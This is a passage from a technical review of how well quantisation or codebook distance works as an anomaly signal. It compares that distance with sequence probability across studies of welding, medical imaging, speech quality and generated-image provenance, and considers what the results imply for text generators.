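A study of arc welding compared quantisation error with several measures of confidence, and quantisation error did poorly. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of when conditions had changed enough for their model to need retraining. The model predicted weld quality from the current and voltage in each welding cycle. They trained it on 48,758 cycles from overlap joints and tested it on 104,531 from T-joints, where heat spreads differently.

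Their main model combines a VQ-VAE with a Transformer, which predicts each codebook entry from the earlier ones and also classifies the weld. They report their own OOD-Score (for "out of distribution") instead of an AUROC. With their settings it simplifies to

1 − F_new / (1.5 · F_familiar),

where each F is the F1-score of the quality predictions, on unfamiliar and familiar data respectively. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

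| Signal | OOD-Score |
|---|---|
| Probability of the sequence of codebook entries | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| Vacuity, an estimate of missing evidence | 0.34 ± 0.02 |
| Top probability of the classifier | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.28 ± 0.07 |
| ODIN, an adjusted form of top probability | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Quantisation error | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.05 ± 0.14 |

Hahn and colleagues conclude that sequence probability is the best signal, but the formula gives a score of 0.33 even if the classifier does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar data. A score of 0.20 implies that the predictions were about 1.2 times as good on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what a detector should find, and 0.35 implies almost no difference (own arithmetic). The standard deviations are also large. The study therefore gives little support to quantisation error, but it isn't strong evidence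 for sequence probability either. In a simpler model without the Transformer, quantisation error scored 0.19 and top probability 0.14, so the order of those two signals reversed.

Hahn and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder worked well on the new joint while the classifier did not. If so, the T-joint vectors were close to codebook entries even when the predictions were unreliable. A small distance would then mean only that the encoder could represent the input, and the error would have arisen later in the system.

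### Valid entries in an abnormal order

Like the nearest-token distance, quantisation error treats each vector separately, so it can't detect an abnormal combination of ordinary parts. A detector that scores the probability of the whole sequence can. Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Latent Space Restoration Using Vector Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, used one on medical scans. Their VQ-VAE turns a slice of a brain scan into a 20-by-20 grid of codebook entries. A second network, trained on normal scans, estimates the probability of each entry given the ones before it. The anomaly score for a slice is

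Σ −log p(entry | earlier entries),

counting only the terms above 7.

Suppose the encoder's vector lies exactly on a common codebook entry, but that entry has a probability of only 0.0005 given the preceding entries. The quantisation error is zero, but the sequence score rises by 7.6. An entry with a probability of 0.01 would have a term of 4.6, which is below the cut-off and so isn't counted (own arithmetic).

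The sequence score identified abnormal brain slices with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder without a codebook. For abdominal scans, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.65. Naval Marimont and Tarroni used only four scans of each kind, with artificial anomalies, and tuned their thresholds on the same scans, so performance on new patients could be lower. They also report that a VQ-VAE with enough capacity can reconstruct abnormal regions, which makes its full training loss a poor anomaly score. That loss includes the quantisation error, which they didn't test separately.

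Later work extended the method to three dimensions. *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* (2022) used the probabilities to map where a scan looks unusual. In *Generative AI for Medical Imaging* (2023), sequence probability separated one set of brain scans from eight other kinds of scan with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. This was an easy test because most of the other kinds showed a different organ, such as the liver or the lungs.

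Sequence probability also has weaknesses. *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models* (2023) notes that likelihood models tend to focus on low-level image features, and *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists sensitivity to compression level among the criticisms.

Speech allows a more direct comparison between distance and sequence probability. SpeechLMScore, in the earlier table, converts a recording to discrete tokens and measures how probable their sequence is. VQScore did better than SpeechLMScore on three of the four sets of damaged recordings and about the same on the fourth. On synthetic speech from the 2022 VoiceMOS challenge, however, VQScore's correlation with human ratings was about 0.46, compared with 0.58 for the best version of SpeechLMScore.

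Fu and colleagues offer two explanations for VQScore's weaker results on synthetic speech. It had less than a tenth as much training data as SpeechLMScore, and each frame of synthetic speech may look clean on its own, while listeners judge how naturally the frames follow one another. SpeechLMScore's weakness on damaged recordings may arise because slight noise might not change any token. Converting speech to tokens discards the distance to the nearest entry, so SpeechLMScore, which measures sequence probability, can't use it. VQScore uses that distance but ignores the order of the entries.

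The same limitation applies to text. The earlier loop of "tea" had a distance of zero throughout, and a fluent but false sentence such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could too. A check on sequence probability would probably flag "Sydney is the capital of gravel", but it might well miss the sentence about Australia, because people often make that mistake. Sequence probability can also favour repetitive text, as the results on generative perplexity showed.

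### When a small distance identifies generated images

The studies so far treat a large distance as suspicious, but for images from a generator that uses a codebook, a small distance is the informative signal. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (Zhao, Kerner and colleagues, 2026) aims to establish whether a particular model made an image. Such models generate a sequence of codebook entries and decode it into pixels. A network that reverses the decoder should therefore recover vectors very close to those entries, whereas a photograph should give larger distances because it never passed through the codebook.

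Distance alone identified 99.9% of images generated by a model called RAR, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet. This result required a specially trained inverse of the decoder. With RAR's original encoder, a score that combined distance with reconstruction error identified only 6.2%. For VAR, a model that adds together entries at several scales, distance identified 0.4% of generated images when entries were chosen the standard way and 95.0% after a slower search for the best combination.

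Zhao and colleagues used the distance to trace images to their source, not to judge their quality. The photographs were farther from the codebook than the generated images, although nothing was wrong with them, so an anomaly detector that treated distance as a sign of poor quality would rate the generated images above the real ones. The RAR and VAR results also show that the same image can appear close to the codebook or far from it, depending on how the researcher recovers the vectors.

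Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *D3QE* that real images use many rare codebook entries, while generated images concentrate on common ones. Their detector combines these frequencies with quantisation errors and general image features. The frequencies serve a similar purpose to word entropy in the checks on repetitive text.

### What carries over to text generators

A VQ-VAE encodes an existing input, such as a recording or a photograph, and its quantisation error can rise because the encoder wasn't trained to place that kind of input near the codebook. A text generator's final vector is its own output and doesn't encode an existing item. The generator may also have learned to produce vectors near a token whether or not the token fits, as the experiments with weak noise in Difformer suggested. The correlations and AUROCs above therefore can't be used to estimate how well a nearest-token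 monitor would work.

The speech results do make it plausible that the distance could serve a narrower purpose, detecting vectors that the sampler has left unfinished, as in ELF's eight-step samples. Such vectors are probably the closest equivalent in text to the noise in individual speech frames, which codebook distance did detect. But leftover noise in a text generator can be harmless, while noise in a recording directly affects what listeners hear and rate.

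The evidence against using distance alone applies better to text generation. The argument about abnormal combinations holds for any score that treats positions separately, whatever network produced the vectors. The synthetic speech test is also the closest of these tests to text generation, because the ratings are of a machine's own output, and VQScore's correlation was lower there than on any of the four sets of recordings. Even in that test, the vectors came from a separate encoder that processed the finished audio, not from inside the speech generator.

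Guidance is likely to cause false alarms in text, as cloud did here, because guided text can be better than unguided text despite its larger distances. The advantage of cosine over Euclidean distance is less certain to transfer to text, because Fu and colleagues trained their model with cosine similarity.

The comparison is closer when one network receives vectors from another without rounding, because those vectors are outside inputs, as recordings and photographs are for a VQ-VAE. The receiving network might therefore detect accidental corruption by measuring each vector's distance to the nearest token embedding. These studies don't show whether this would detect deliberate attacks, because nobody had optimised the noise, burns or defects to stay close to the codebook.
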